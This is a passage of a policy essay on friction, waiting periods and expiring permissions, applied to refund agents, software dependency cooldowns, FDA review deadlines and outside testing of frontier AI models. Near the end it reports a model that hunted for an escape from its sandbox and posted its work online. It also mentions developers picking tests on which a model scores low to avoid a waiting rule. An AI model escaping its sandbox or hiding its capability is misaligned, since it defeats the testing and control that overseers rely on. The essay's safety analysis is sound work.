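Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* proposes a *double opt-in* for sales by salespeople who call uninvited. After signing, the customer would have to contact the company between 24 and 48 hours later to confirm, or the contract would lapse. The seller would not be allowed to contact the customer in the meantime. In 1970 the National Consumer Law Center, an American advocacy group, had drafted a similar model law, under which a sale away from the seller's premises would bind only a buyer who later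 confirmed it in writing.

Harrison and a colleague, Josh Newton, tested the two arrangements in an online survey of 759 people. Those with a cooling-off right did not change their minds, even when the alternative was considered better. That supports the diagnosis, although choosing in a survey is very different from cancelling a real contract with a salesperson. About 30 per cent of people responded only when the seller contacted them to ask whether they still wanted to opt in, which is a problem for the proposed remedy. If the law banned that call, their contracts would lapse, even though some of them presumably wanted the product.

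Under a cooling-off right, some people end up with things they don't want because they never get round to cancelling. With a double opt-in, some people instead miss out on things they do want because they never get round to confirming. Missing out is clearly the smaller problem when the purchase is an expensive course that most buyers regret, but it may not be when it is an electrician's visit to a house with no power.

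### Whether the right improves sellers' behaviour

Cancellations could also be rare because sellers stopped bullying customers once they knew those customers could cancel. Fred McChesney, a critic of the FTC's rule, accepted in 1984 that this might have happened, but thought it just as likely that most customers had been satisfied all along.

Some officials did report a change. Before the federal rule, the president of the Maryland Consumers Association said that the association had received no complaints about home sales since the state's own law took effect. In Michigan, by contrast, the consumer council received 68 complaints about door-to-door sales in a year despite a state law. The buyer had tried to cancel within three business days in only seven of those cases.

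The 1981 consumer survey provides the nearest thing to a controlled comparison, because some states had a cooling-off law for telephone sales and others did not. In states with a law, 77 per cent of buyers were very satisfied with what they had bought by phone, compared with 70 per cent elsewhere. Deterrence would produce a difference in this direction, but the samples were small. People in states without a law were also slightly more likely to believe that they could cancel, so it is hard to see how awareness of the right could have produced the difference.

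Sellers' own reports provide little evidence of deterrence. In the 1981 survey of executives, 69 per cent said the rule had made no difference to their company. Of those who knew their company's practices before the rule, 81 per cent said the company had already let customers cancel. In 2010, 83 per cent of Sovern's respondents said the right had cost them nothing or very little. The low cost could mean that sellers had reformed or that nobody used the right.

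The effect of telling people about the right is better evidence. It seems to have mattered to the contractors' customers, and enormously to the people who bought the seminar courses. A reminder that they could cancel should have made little difference if pressure selling had disappeared and buyers were content. Many buyers evidently still regret their purchases under these laws, so deterrence can't explain most of the low cancellation rates, though it may have driven out some of the worst sellers.

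### Holding the transaction first

In Victoria, people moving into a retirement village must receive the documents at least 21 days before they sign, and they have a three-day cooling-off period afterwards. Consumer Affairs Victoria interviewed three village operators, and none had ever seen a resident use the cooling-off period, because anyone with doubts had already withdrawn before signing.

Builders told the interviewers much the same. Customers buying a new house in Victoria go through 12 to 15 weeks of quotes, soil tests and drawings before signing the final contract, and 20 to 25 per cent of them pull out during that time. The telephone survey found nobody who had cancelled a building contract after signing. Some of the early withdrawals had causes other than the wait, since customers also learned the full price along the way and some were probably comparing builders. Still, people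 seem much more willing to pull out before signing than after, even when they lose part of a deposit.

Making everyone wait can provoke opposition. A 1974 US law made home buyers wait at least 12 days between receiving a statement of their costs and completing the purchase. Some waited far longer, and some observers suspected lenders of prolonging the wait to discredit the law. Buyers who wanted to move in were furious, and a crowd at a Green Bay Packers game surrounded a senator and chanted against the law. Later rules cut the period to one business day.

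Regulators have since used waiting periods for risky investments. Hong Kong's banking regulator makes retail banks wait at least two days before selling certain complex products to some customers, according to the Hong Kong Consumer Council. Since October 2023, Britain has required crypto firms to make first-time customers wait at least 24 hours before they can invest. The firm must then ask whether the customer wants to go on. Counting the customers who never come back would overstate the rule's effect, because some will have bought from another firm and others were only curious.

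Bank holds have a different purpose, because the person asking for the transfer may be a thief. In Singapore, when someone activates a bank's security token on a new device, the bank blocks risky steps for 12 hours, such as adding a payee or raising the transfer limit. British banks may hold a payment for up to 72 hours when they have reason to suspect fraud, such as an unusual transfer to a new payee. A right to cancel afterwards would help little, because stolen money can leave the receiving account within minutes.

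These holds can work even if the person making the request never calms down. The thief will be just as keen in 12 hours, but by then the real account holder may have seen an alert and rung the bank. A wait can work against a determined requester if it gives someone else time to notice and that person has the power to stop the transaction. If nobody reads the alert, the wait only delays the thief.

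### A trial permission for the refund agent

Suppose the retailer's support team asks for a 30-day trial in which the customer-service agent can issue refunds of up to $50. The retailer could then let the permission continue unless someone revokes it, or let it expire unless someone renews it. The consumer evidence suggests this choice matters a good deal.

By the end of the month, the team will be used to the agent. Two of its members may have moved to other work, and the manager who argued for the trial won't be eager to report that it went badly. If the permission continues by default, all of this makes it more likely to stay in place, and a busy owner with vague doubts probably won't revoke it.

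In an invented example, a retail group runs 100 of these trials, and 10 of the agents make too many bad refunds. If permissions continue by default, the owners revoke four of the 10 and overlook six. If permissions expire by default, the owners carelessly renew one bad agent and forget to renew nine of the 90 good ones. Expiry therefore stops five more bad agents but needlessly interrupts nine good ones. It is the better default if leaving a bad agent running does more than 1.8 times as much damage as interrupting a good one (nine divided by five).

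That condition should be easy to meet for refunds. Someone will notice within a day that the agent has stopped issuing refunds, whereas small losses from a bad agent could go on for months. The answer could be different for an agent that blocks fraudulent orders, because a forgotten renewal would leave the shop unprotected over a weekend.

Expiry helps only if renewal requires a real decision. Under Parkinson and colleagues' leases, the agent does the renewing, and if nobody checks, the permission continues almost by default. A person outside the support team could decide instead, using the trial's record of disputed and mistaken refunds. Harrison's ban on calls from the seller suggests also letting that person read the record before the support team makes its case.

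The trial also has to be long enough for problems to appear. If the team receives the permission on the first of the month but doesn't switch it on until the twentieth, the owner will have only ten days of refunds to judge, and the finance department may not yet have checked any of them. The retailer could avoid the vacuum-cleaner problem by starting the trial period at the first real refund and setting the renewal date after the first accounts come in.

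Neither default recovers money that has already been paid out. The retailer may accept that risk for refunds to the card that paid for the order during a trial with a $50 limit. A request for a refund to a different card looks more like a transfer to a new payee, so the retailer could hold the payment for a day and alert the customer at the address already on file.

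## Friction as a cost: whom sludge turns away

A long form can stop an expansion that people still want. Suppose the retailer's support team must complete a security questionnaire before its customer-service agent can issue refunds, and answering it takes $2,000 of staff time. The team won't apply if it expects the refund tool to save it $1,500, but it will if it expects to save $20,000. This sort of friction works like a price, which people pay when they expect to gain more than it costs them.

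The team weighs the effort of completing the questionnaire against its own gain. It has no particular reason to consider the losses of customers whom the agent wrongly refuses. So even if nobody at the retailer reads the questionnaire, it will still stop the requests that matter least to the people making them, however safe or dangerous those requests are.

### Sludge and sludge audits

*Nudge*, a 2008 book by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes how the presentation of a choice affects what people choose. In *Nudge, not sludge* (2018), Thaler called sludge "essentially nudging for evil", and he told Quartz that its two characteristics are "friction and bad intentions".

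Sunstein defines sludge as "excessive or unjustified frictions". For AI approvals, this is more useful than a definition that requires bad intentions, because the people who write security questionnaires nearly always mean well.

Sunstein proposes that organisations regularly carry out *sludge audits*, cataloguing the burdens their friction creates and deciding how much of it to remove. The retailer could time each part of its questionnaire and count the teams that start it but never finish. It could also check which answers had ever led a reviewer to refuse or change a request. Teams that never started would be harder to find, like the ten business units in the earlier example that heard about a wait and never asked.

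Friction can help officials gather information they need, and it can ration a benefit so that it goes to the people who need it most. In *Sludge and Ordeals*, Sunstein finds that these defences of friction are usually more attractive in principle than in practice. The rationing defence matters most here, because a company that relies on paperwork to keep AI systems safe is assuming that the paperwork stops the right requests.

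### How much difference a small hassle makes

Subscriptions normally renew automatically until the customer's payment card expires or goes missing. The customer then usually has to enter the new card's details or lose the service. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used card replacements to measure the effect of this small hassle on about 635,000 subscriptions to ten popular American services. The services lost about 2 per cent of their original subscribers in an ordinary month, but about 8 per cent a month in the two months around a card replacement.

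The more likely explanation is that many customers had been paying for something they no longer wanted. Some might have moved the subscription to another card, but spending on groceries and petrol returned to normal on the new card, so most customers were still using it. Einav and colleagues estimated that customers' failure to cancel unwanted subscriptions raises sellers' revenue by 87 per cent on average if the cause is inattention, and by 120 per cent if it is the effort of switching. For one service, the average subscription would have lasted 3.9 months instead of 14.2 if customers had been fully attentive.

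The data fit both explanations about equally well, whether customers forget about a subscription or decide that cancelling isn't worth the trouble. Einav and colleagues think inattention is probably the larger cause. Some of the customers who left at card replacement may also have liked the service, but not enough to type in a new card number. The study therefore shows that which option requires action matters a great deal, but it can't measure how much the effort itself deters people.

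Amazon deliberately built friction into cancelling Prime, its paid membership with free delivery. Customers could join in one or two clicks, but to leave they had to go through what the FTC's lawsuit called a "four-page, six-click, fifteen-option" process, according to Vice. Amazon called this process Iliad internally. Its goal, according to an internal document described in a September 2025 order of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington in *Federal Trade Commission v. Amazon.com, Inc*, was to improve the company's ability to keep members who tried to cancel.

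Cancellations fell by 14 per cent after Amazon introduced Iliad, according to internal documents that Vice described. Other changes may have contributed to the fall, and some members may have been happy to accept one of the cheaper plans that Iliad offered. But the FTC had evidence that many people who started to cancel and didn't finish used no Prime benefits for the next 90 days, so they had presumably wanted to leave.

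Amazon had evidence that customers could easily find and complete the cancellation process, and the judge left it to a jury to decide whether cancelling was "simple", as the law requires. The two sides settled soon after the trial began, before the jury reached a verdict. Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, and to let customers cancel by the same method they had used to sign up, according to the FTC. CBS News reported that Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Amazon said it had already made the required changes, some of them years earlier, according to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025).

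The refunds also involved some friction. Amazon automatically paid customers who had used no more than three Prime benefits in a year, but many others had to file a claim by July 2026, according to AARP's *Millions of Customers Will Soon Receive up to $200*. By September, Amazon had paid out only $845 million. A revised order then widened eligibility and dropped the claim forms, so all remaining payments go out automatically, according to Lake's *Amazon is cutting checks to millions of customers*. The forms probably explain some of the shortfall, but the narrow eligibility rules must have contributed too.

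### Two studies of who gives up

These cases show that friction changes what people do, but a safety rule also needs to stop the right people. Researchers have most closely studied whom friction stops in public benefit programs, where officials can check whether the people who gave up would have qualified.

In *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), Deshpande and Li studied 118 closures of US Social Security field offices. These offices help people apply for disability benefits but don't decide who is disabled enough to receive them, so a closure makes applying harder without changing the medical test. Deshpande and Li compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs several years later.

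After a closure, applications fell by 10 per cent and the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16 per cent. Both would have fallen by the same percentage if the people who gave up had been typical applicants. In each postcode area, a closure led to 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer approvals every three months. So nearly four in five of the people who gave up would have qualified, assuming the closure didn't affect decisions about anyone else. The same figures imply that only about half of all applicants qualified.

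The added hassle was modest compared with the value of the benefits. The drive to the nearest open office was about 10 minutes longer, walk-in visitors waited about five minutes more, and processing took an extra three or four days. Crowding at the remaining offices explained 54 per cent of the fall in applications, while driving distance explained 4 per cent. The effect was largest among people with little education, low earnings and moderately severe conditions.

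Deshpande and Li estimated that the closures cost society $5.40 for every dollar of benefit. Their estimate uses the government's standard of who deserves help. If only the most severely disabled people deserve it, the closures did more good than harm. Whether friction screens well therefore depends partly on what it is supposed to screen for.

*Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in Indonesia that had the opposite result. The researchers worked with the government on a programme that pays very poor families about $130 a year for six years, and randomly divided 400 villages into two groups. In one, officials visited households on a list and automatically enrolled those that passed a test based on their possessions, such as a motorbike. In the other, people who wanted the money had to travel a few kilometres and queue to take the same test, and lost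 about half a day's work.

Families in the application villages who received the money were poorer, consuming 21 per cent less per person than recipients in the other villages. The requirement put off some people who needed help, as only about 60 per cent of the very poorest households applied. But the very poorest were still twice as likely to receive the money as under automatic enrolment, partly because the officials' lists had missed some of them.

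Alatas and colleagues concluded that richer households in Indonesia mostly stayed away because they expected to fail the test. Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser's 1982 theory, that queues screen out richer people because their time is worth more, doesn't seem to be the main explanation there. When the researchers moved some application sites further away, fewer people applied, but rich and poor dropped out in about equal proportions. The extra distance therefore didn't improve the mix of applicants beyond what a smaller hassle already had.

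The type of hassle probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. Almost anyone can join a queue, but a disability claim requires medical records and long forms. Deshpande and Li show in an appendix that the 1982 theory predicts the opposite if the cost of applying is mental effort instead of time, because the people who most need help may find the forms hardest. Another difference is that the Indonesian requirement replaced an official list that left people out, while the American closures only took away help with applying.

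Friction in an AI approval process could turn away careful teams or teams with unsafe agents. If the questionnaire takes specialist knowledge to complete, a careful team with no security expert may give up, while a careless team with a practised form-filler gets through. But a team whose refund agent is easy to trick may decide that applying isn't worth the effort if it expects a competent reviewer to find the weakness.

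### A hundred requests

Simple arithmetic shows how paperwork can make the mix of approved requests riskier. Suppose teams at a company make 100 requests to expand what their AI agents can do, of which 90 are safe and 10 are risky. The safe requests are worth between $0 and $1,000 to the teams that make them, and the risky ones between $0 and $4,000, with values spread evenly over each range. The company then introduces paperwork that costs $500 to complete and approves every request that includes it.

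Half of the safe requests are worth less than $500, so 45 of them disappear. One-eighth of the risky ones are worth less than that, so on average 1.25 disappear. That leaves 45 safe requests and 8.75 risky ones, and the risky share rises from 10 per cent to about 16 per cent.

Suppose the values are reversed, with safe requests worth up to $4,000 and risky ones up to $1,000. The same paperwork stops 11.25 safe requests and five risky ones, and the risky share of the remaining requests falls to 6 per cent.

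| | Safe requests that go ahead | Risky requests that go ahead | Risky share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No paperwork | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| $500 of paperwork, risky requests worth more | 45 | 8.75 | 16% |
| $500 of paperwork, safe requests worth more | 78.75 | 5 | 6% |

The risky share falls only if the paperwork stops a larger proportion of the risky requests than of the safe ones. Deshpande and Li use an equivalent test for benefits. They divide the proportion of successful claims that remain by the proportion of all applications that remain, and a result above 1 means the friction raised the successful share of applications. For the office closures, the result is 0.84 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.93. If safe requests are treated as the successful claims, the result is also about 0.93 for the first version of the example and about 1.04 for the reversed version.

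The number of risky expansions falls in both versions, so a worse mix does not mean more harm. The versions differ in how much it costs to prevent each risky expansion. In the first, the teams lose about $38,000 in completed paperwork and abandoned requests, which prevents 1.25 risky expansions at roughly $31,000 each. In the reversed version, the cost is about $9,000 each. If a risky expansion would do $1 million of damage, even the first version is worthwhile, though there may well be a cheaper way to get the same protection.

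Many AI requests probably resemble the first version. Raising a refund limit from $50 to $500 saves the support team more work and also lets an attacker take more. Powers that nobody needs are more like the reversed version. The coding assistant described earlier could use about 40 tools for a job that took two. The rest were almost useless to its user but gave an attacker more to work with. If the user had had to justify each tool in a sentence, they would probably have dropped most of them.

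### Matching the burden to the risk

The company in the example could do better by first spending a few minutes sorting requests by risk. Suppose this crude sorting labels 8 of the 10 risky requests as high-risk, along with 18 of the 90 safe ones. Requests labeled high-risk now require $2,000 of work, and the rest go straight through.

If risky requests are worth up to $4,000, as in the first version, four of the eight labelled risky drop out. The other four go ahead, along with the two wrongly labelled safe. All 18 safe requests labelled risky drop out, because none is worth more than $1,000, but the other 72 proceed without any paperwork. The company ends up with 72 safe expansions and six risky ones, compared with 45 and 8.75 under the flat $500 charge, so even rough sorting does better than a uniform burden on both counts.

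The sorting should rely on facts that the requester can't easily distort, such as whether the agent can move money or reads messages from strangers. If teams are asked "How risky is this tool?", they are tempted to give whichever answer gets them through fastest. The $2,000 is better spent on having the team try to trick its own agent into paying false refunds, which teaches the company something about the agent, than on a long form, which may only wear people down. The four labelled requests that survive are the ones teams want most, so price alone won't stop them, and somebody has to be able to refuse.

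Removing a power from an AI system should be easier than granting it. A retailer could require a review before its agent starts issuing refunds but let anyone on the support desk switch refunds off with one click. Amazon Prime, by contrast, was easier to join than to cancel. The FTC alleged that Amazon made its customer-service staff send callers back to the online cancellation process, although the staff could have cancelled the memberships themselves. The retailer would make a similar mistake if a worried employee had to persuade the manager who had championed the refund agent before anyone could stop it.

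The team will hesitate to use even an easy off switch on a mere suspicion if they have to repeat the whole $2,000 review to restore the agent's permission to issue refunds. The retailer could let them restore that permission quickly when an investigation finds nothing wrong and the agent hasn't changed in the meantime.

People don't remove permissions they have forgotten about, which is another reason to make permissions expire. For subscriptions, Einav and colleagues estimated that making customers choose every six months whether to renew would remove a little under half of the extra revenue that sellers get from inertia. The proportion could be quite different for permissions, but the estimate suggests that twice-yearly renewal would leave many unwanted permissions in place between renewal dates.

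### Large firms and small ones

A common objection to required reviews is that large companies can handle the paperwork more easily than small ones. Suppose a regulator requires a safety file that costs $20,000 to prepare for any agent that can issue refunds. A national retailer whose agent would save $2 million a year will hardly notice the expense, but a six-person shop whose agent would save $8,000 will give up the idea. The retailer can also hire a specialist and reuse most of the file for its next agent. It may even welcome the rule if the rule keeps smaller competitors from catching up.

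This is unfair to the shop and also poor screening. The national retailer's agent deals with far more customers, so a fault in it can do far more damage. Yet the flat cost stops the shop's agent and lets the retailer's through, much as the $500 of paperwork mostly stopped safe requests.

The usual remedy is to exempt small firms or give them lighter duties. That works well when harm grows with the number of customers, as it does with refunds. But a six-person company can sell an agent that reads hospital records or controls industrial equipment, and an exemption based on staff or revenue would let that agent skip review. An exemption based on what the agent can do and how many people it can affect would still spare a small shop whose refund agent has a $50 limit and serves a few dozen customers a day.

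Small firms that do need a review could get help with it. The American field offices did not decide who qualified for disability benefits, yet many people who would have qualified stopped applying when the offices closed. A regulator could employ people to help small firms complete a safety file without lowering the standard. If several shops buy the same refund agent, its supplier could test it once and let each shop submit the results. Each shop would then only have to describe its own refund limit and the accounts the agent can reach.

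## Waiting so that tests can find faults

A waiting period can make a refund agent safer if someone uses the time to find and fix faults. During a two-week wait, for example, a tester may discover that a customer can collect two refunds by sending the same complaint from two email addresses. The team can then fix this before the agent goes live. The wait can help in this way even if the support team is just as keen on the agent at the end as it was at the start.

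### How much testing is worth its cost

Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the agent has a serious fault, which would cost the retailer $5 million if the agent went live with it. The expected loss is then $100,000. If the fault exists, testers have roughly a one-in-ten chance of finding it each day until they do. Each day of delay costs $1,000, mostly in wages for people who issue refunds by hand.

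Let p be the probability of a fault, L the loss it would cause, λ the rate per day at which testers discover it, and c the cost of each day's delay. Then

expected cost after T days = pLe^(−λT) + cT

The term e^(−λT) is the chance that testers have still not found an existing fault after T days. At a rate λ of 0.1 per day, this chance is about one half after a week and one tenth after 23 days.

The first day of testing removes nearly $10,000 of expected loss and costs $1,000. Later days remove less, because testers have probably found the fault by then if there is one. The retailer should stop when another day would remove only as much expected loss as it costs, which happens when λpLe^(−λT) = c. Solving for T gives

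T = ln(λpL/c)/λ

For the refund agent this is ln(10)/0.1, or about 23 days. The expected cost falls from $100,000 to about $33,000, with $23,000 from the delay and $10,000 from the remaining risk.

| Discovery rate per day | Best wait | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (nobody tests) | None | $100,000 |
| 0.02 | 35 days | $85,000 |
| 0.1 | 23 days | $33,000 |
| 0.5 | 8 days | $10,000 |

If nobody tests during the wait, waiting only adds cost, and a 14-day wait raises the expected cost to $114,000. If testing finds faults at a rate below 0.01 a day, even the first day of waiting costs more than it saves.

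Faster testing shortens the best wait and lowers the expected cost. Raising the testing rate from 0.1 to 0.5 a day saves about $23,000, so hiring extra testers is worthwhile for the retailer if they cost less than that. Doubling the wait to 46 days with the same testers would raise the expected cost to about $47,000.

The formula assumes that testers discover faults at a constant rate, but in practice they tend to find the easy ones early. Suppose half of the possible faults are easy, with a discovery rate of 0.2 a day, and the tests can never reveal the other half. The average rate at the start is still 0.1 a day, but the best wait is now under 12 days. The expected cost doubles to about $66,500 because half of the original risk remains however long the retailer waits.

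It also assumes that the team fixes whatever the testers find. If the head of sales has already promised customers a launch date, the team may leave some faults unfixed. If the team fixes only half of them, the retailer's lowest expected cost is about $76,000, with a wait of 16 days. A hurried fix can also add a new fault.

The discovery rate is the hardest of these numbers to know. The retailer could estimate it by planting ten faults in a copy of the agent and seeing how many the testers find. If they find five in a week, that would suggest a rate of about 0.1 a day, although real faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

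### Software releases that wait a week

Programmers build much of their software from *packages*, pieces of code that other people publish in online registries such as npm and PyPI. An attacker who takes over a package author's account can publish a malicious version, and thousands of projects may install it automatically before anyone notices. Some projects therefore use a *dependency cooldown*, which means they ignore each new version until it has been public for a set time, such as seven days.

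In November 2025 the programmer William Woodruff examined ten attacks of this kind. In eight of them the attacker had less than a week to do damage (Nesbitt, 2026, *package managers need to cool down*), so a seven-day wait would have protected anyone who used it. According to Woodruff, quoted in *on dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025), a 14-day wait would have stopped all but one. More recent attacks have ended even sooner. In March 2026 an attacker hijacked axios, one of npm's most widely used packages, and the malicious versions were gone within hours (Schneider, *Dependency cooldowns*). The same happened with LiteLLM, a package on PyPI.

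The attack that outlasted 14 days was on xz, a compression tool, and was discovered after five weeks. A malicious maintainer had spent years preparing it. If every attack had the same 80 per cent chance of discovery each week, only about one in 3,000 would last that long, but one of Woodruff's ten did. The formula's constant rate fits these attacks poorly because clumsy ones are found quickly, while a patient attacker can stay hidden for longer than most companies would be willing to wait.

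The sample of ten also includes only attacks that somebody detected. If other malicious releases have gone unnoticed, the true share caught within a week is lower than 80 per cent.

A more basic objection is that waiting works only because other people don't wait. Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, describes those who install at once as unpaid testers whose misfortune alerts everyone else. If every project waited a week, the first victims might appear on the eighth day. For the same reason, insanitybit denies that Woodruff's count shows what would happen if everyone waited. The ten attackers expected their targets to update quickly, and attackers who expected a delay might behave differently.

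Supporters of waiting reply that a new version is public during the wait, so security firms can scan it before anyone installs it. Paterson agrees that automated scanners have become good. But scanners don't catch everything. The xz attack was discovered because a system was running slower than expected, and insanitybit asks whether slower adoption would merely have delayed its discovery. In the formula, part of λ comes from people examining the code and part from people using it, and the second part disappears if everyone waits. How much that matters depends on how many attacks scanners would catch without any victims. Woodruff's count doesn't measure this, because it covers only how quickly attacks ended.

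Paterson proposes instead that the registry itself hold every new version in a queue. During the wait, the registry would run scanners, publish the changes for anyone to inspect, let volunteers try the new version and notify the package's maintainers. If an attacker used one maintainer's stolen password to submit a release, the other maintainers would find out and could stop it. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, already holds packages for 2 to 10 days before they enter its testing edition. Companies in a hurry could pay for a faster manual review. This would fit the formula, because the money would fund more discovery per day.

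Even a useful wait is an inconvenience on most days. Jurković, who installed a seven-day gate at one company, reports that it refused 71 downloads in its first 12 days (Jurković (2026), in *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old*). Every refused download that Jurković checked was a normal release. This is to be expected when attacks are rare, and a company can accept it if programmers can usually work with last week's version.

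Waiting does much more harm when the new version fixes a security hole that attackers already know about. A sensible rule therefore lets urgent fixes through early, but attackers could exploit this exception. As insanitybit points out, an attacker could put malicious code in a new version and then report a security hole in the old one, so that everyone hurries to install the update.

Some waits do harm and bring almost no benefit. After a serious failure, technology companies often freeze all releases for a while. Two Netflix employees, Prachi Jain and Sandhya Narayan, criticise this habit in *The Freeze Paradox* (2026), QCon San Francisco's announcement of their talk. During a freeze, bugs go unfixed and security patches are delayed. When it ends, the backlog goes out all at once. That can leave a company worse off than before, because a fault is harder to trace when fifty changes went live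 on the same morning. A freeze would make more sense if the company used it to test the waiting changes and then released them a few at a time.

### Drug reviews that run into a deadline

A waiting period sets a minimum time for testing, whereas drug regulators in the United States have a target for the maximum. Since the 1990s, drug makers have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return promises to decide quickly. By 2008 the target was to decide on 90 per cent of new drugs within 10 months, or six for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

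Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, and two medical colleagues studied whether these deadlines made approved drugs less safe. They compared approval times before and after the deadlines began, using all new drugs the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). Under the deadlines, many approvals came just before time ran out.

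Since 1993 the FDA had approved 97 drugs in the last two months before a deadline, and 14 per cent of them later showed serious safety problems, compared with 3 per cent of 216 other drugs, according to the trade magazine MM+M. The drugs approved near a deadline were more likely to leave the market for safety reasons or to need new label warnings, Harvard Gazette (2008) reports.

The percentages amount to only about 14 drugs in one group and six or seven in the other, so reclassifying a few cases would change the ratio considerably. The drugs were also not assigned to the two groups at random. The natural explanation for the difference is that reviewers ran out of time and approved drugs they would otherwise have examined further. But reviewers probably also settle the clear cases early and leave the doubtful ones for the final weeks, and some of those drugs might have caused trouble however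 long the review had lasted.

There is some evidence against this second explanation. According to KFF Health News, drugs approved just before a deadline also did worse than drugs that received more time. If difficulty alone explained the problems, the drugs with the longest reviews should have had the most. Time pressure therefore probably did some harm, though the study can't show how much.

Psychiatric Times reports that Carpenter and colleagues recommended more staff and less reliance on deadlines, which they thought would keep reviews just as quick without the added risk. The formula is consistent with this, since doubling the number of reviewers may raise the discovery rate enough to make a 10-month review as good as a much longer one.

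The problem is likely to be worse if the product goes ahead automatically when time runs out. A proposed American framework for frontier AI would require the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate models before release, but developers could release a model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that the rule would be only as strong as CAISI's staffing and tools. A developer would have little reason to help an overworked evaluator finish on time. If the deadline were paused whenever the developer failed to supply something the evaluator had requested, the developer would gain nothing by stalling.

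### How long outsiders have had to test AI models

AI developers test their own models, and many also invite outside organisations to test them before release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the times that developers and testers have made public. miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results. The table gives some of these times from 2025 and 2026. METR is a non-profit that measures what AI models can do by themselves, and SecureBio works on biological risks.

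| Model | Release | Outside tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
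| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

All of these are shorter than the 20 business days, or about four weeks, that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes as appropriate for most such tests. At the refund agent's invented discovery rate of 0.1 a day, testers would find about a quarter of the faults in three days, about half in a week and 94 per cent in four weeks.

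These times are only a partial measure of testing. Many developers published no figure, so the list may not be typical, and each developer's own staff usually had the model for longer. Outside testers do not always work for the whole access period. CAISI had one week with Claude Opus 4.5, which included at least two or three days of active attempts to make the model misbehave. Outsiders may also receive an earlier version than customers get.

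Brief access to a model can rule out whole kinds of test. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their users, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before release. It declined to give a formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. A tester can get through a ready-made set of questions in three days, but one who notices something odd on the second day needs time to design a new experiment. Faults that only such an experiment can reveal are almost never found in the first week, however many people are looking for them.

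Some faults appear only when a model works for a long time. During limited internal use, OpenAI found that a model built for long tasks had spent an hour looking for a way out of its *sandbox*, the sealed-off environment it ran in, and had then posted its work on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. A test that stopped each run after half an hour would have missed this, even if testers had repeated it daily for a month.

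### Starting the clock before anyone uses the model

OpenAI's staff were already using that model when it got out. A wait before public release does not reduce this sort of risk if the developer's staff can use the model in the meantime. The formula for the refund agent assumes that a fault does no harm until the wait ends. That is true if nobody has switched the agent on, but it may be false for months with a frontier model, because staff may be using it before release. Anthropic began using its Claude Mythos model internally on 24 February 2026 and had still not released it to the public four months later, according to AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment*.

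METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues for earlier testing because employees could misuse a powerful model or lose control of it before any customer sees it. Even an unused model on a company's computers is a danger if someone can steal it.

In November 2026, Anna Wang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposed a waiting period before internal use. A developer could use a new model only for safety testing until X days after registering it with an outside auditor. X would start at 10 and might rise to 90. The idea builds on a suggestion in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* that only models trained at least nine months earlier should help with AI research.

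The rule applies to *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved at different points in its training. To register a checkpoint, the developer computes its *hash*, a short string of characters, and sends it to the auditor. Changing any of the model's billions of numbers would almost certainly produce a different hash. The auditor can therefore confirm later that the model in use is the one that went through the waiting period, without holding a copy of it.

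The hash also determines when the waiting period can start. Under an ordinary waiting period, a product team might file early, but a developer can't do so here because nobody can compute the hash of a model that doesn't exist yet. Package registries show why the exact match matters too. On GitHub, someone can move an existing version label to new code, and insanitybit asks why this doesn't at least require the user's approval. A wait based on the label's age wouldn't delay the new code.

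Training could continue during the wait. Suppose the wait is ten days and a developer registers one checkpoint on 1 March and a better one on 6 March. Its staff can use the first from 11 March and the second from 16 March. If the developer registers a checkpoint every day, internal use would stay ten days behind training, and testers would have ten checkpoints to examine at once, although neighbouring checkpoints probably share most of their faults.

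Wang considered stopping further training as well but decided against it, because a pause would give developers a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing. Developers could also keep improving their methods during the pause and make a larger jump when it ended.

A family of models would fall under the waiting rule only once one of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Models below a set capability level would be exempt. Comparing each new model with the last one that waited keeps small untested gains from adding up to a large one. For example, if that model scored 100 on a test and a gain of 10 points counted as substantial, a developer could use models that scored 104 and 108 without waiting. A model that scored 112 would have to wait, even though it was only four points better than its predecessor. A developer that wrongly judged a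 model to be exempt would face a penalty.

Much would depend on who measures capability and how, because a developer that wants to avoid the wait has a reason to choose the tests on which its model does worst.

Under this rule, if testers find a fault on the ninth day and the developer retrains the model to remove it, the retrained model has a new hash and, on a strict reading, must wait another ten days. That is reasonable for a major change, since the fix may have created a new problem, but for a small change it gives the developer a reason to leave the fault unfixed. A shorter second wait, with tests focused on what changed, would weaken that incentive.

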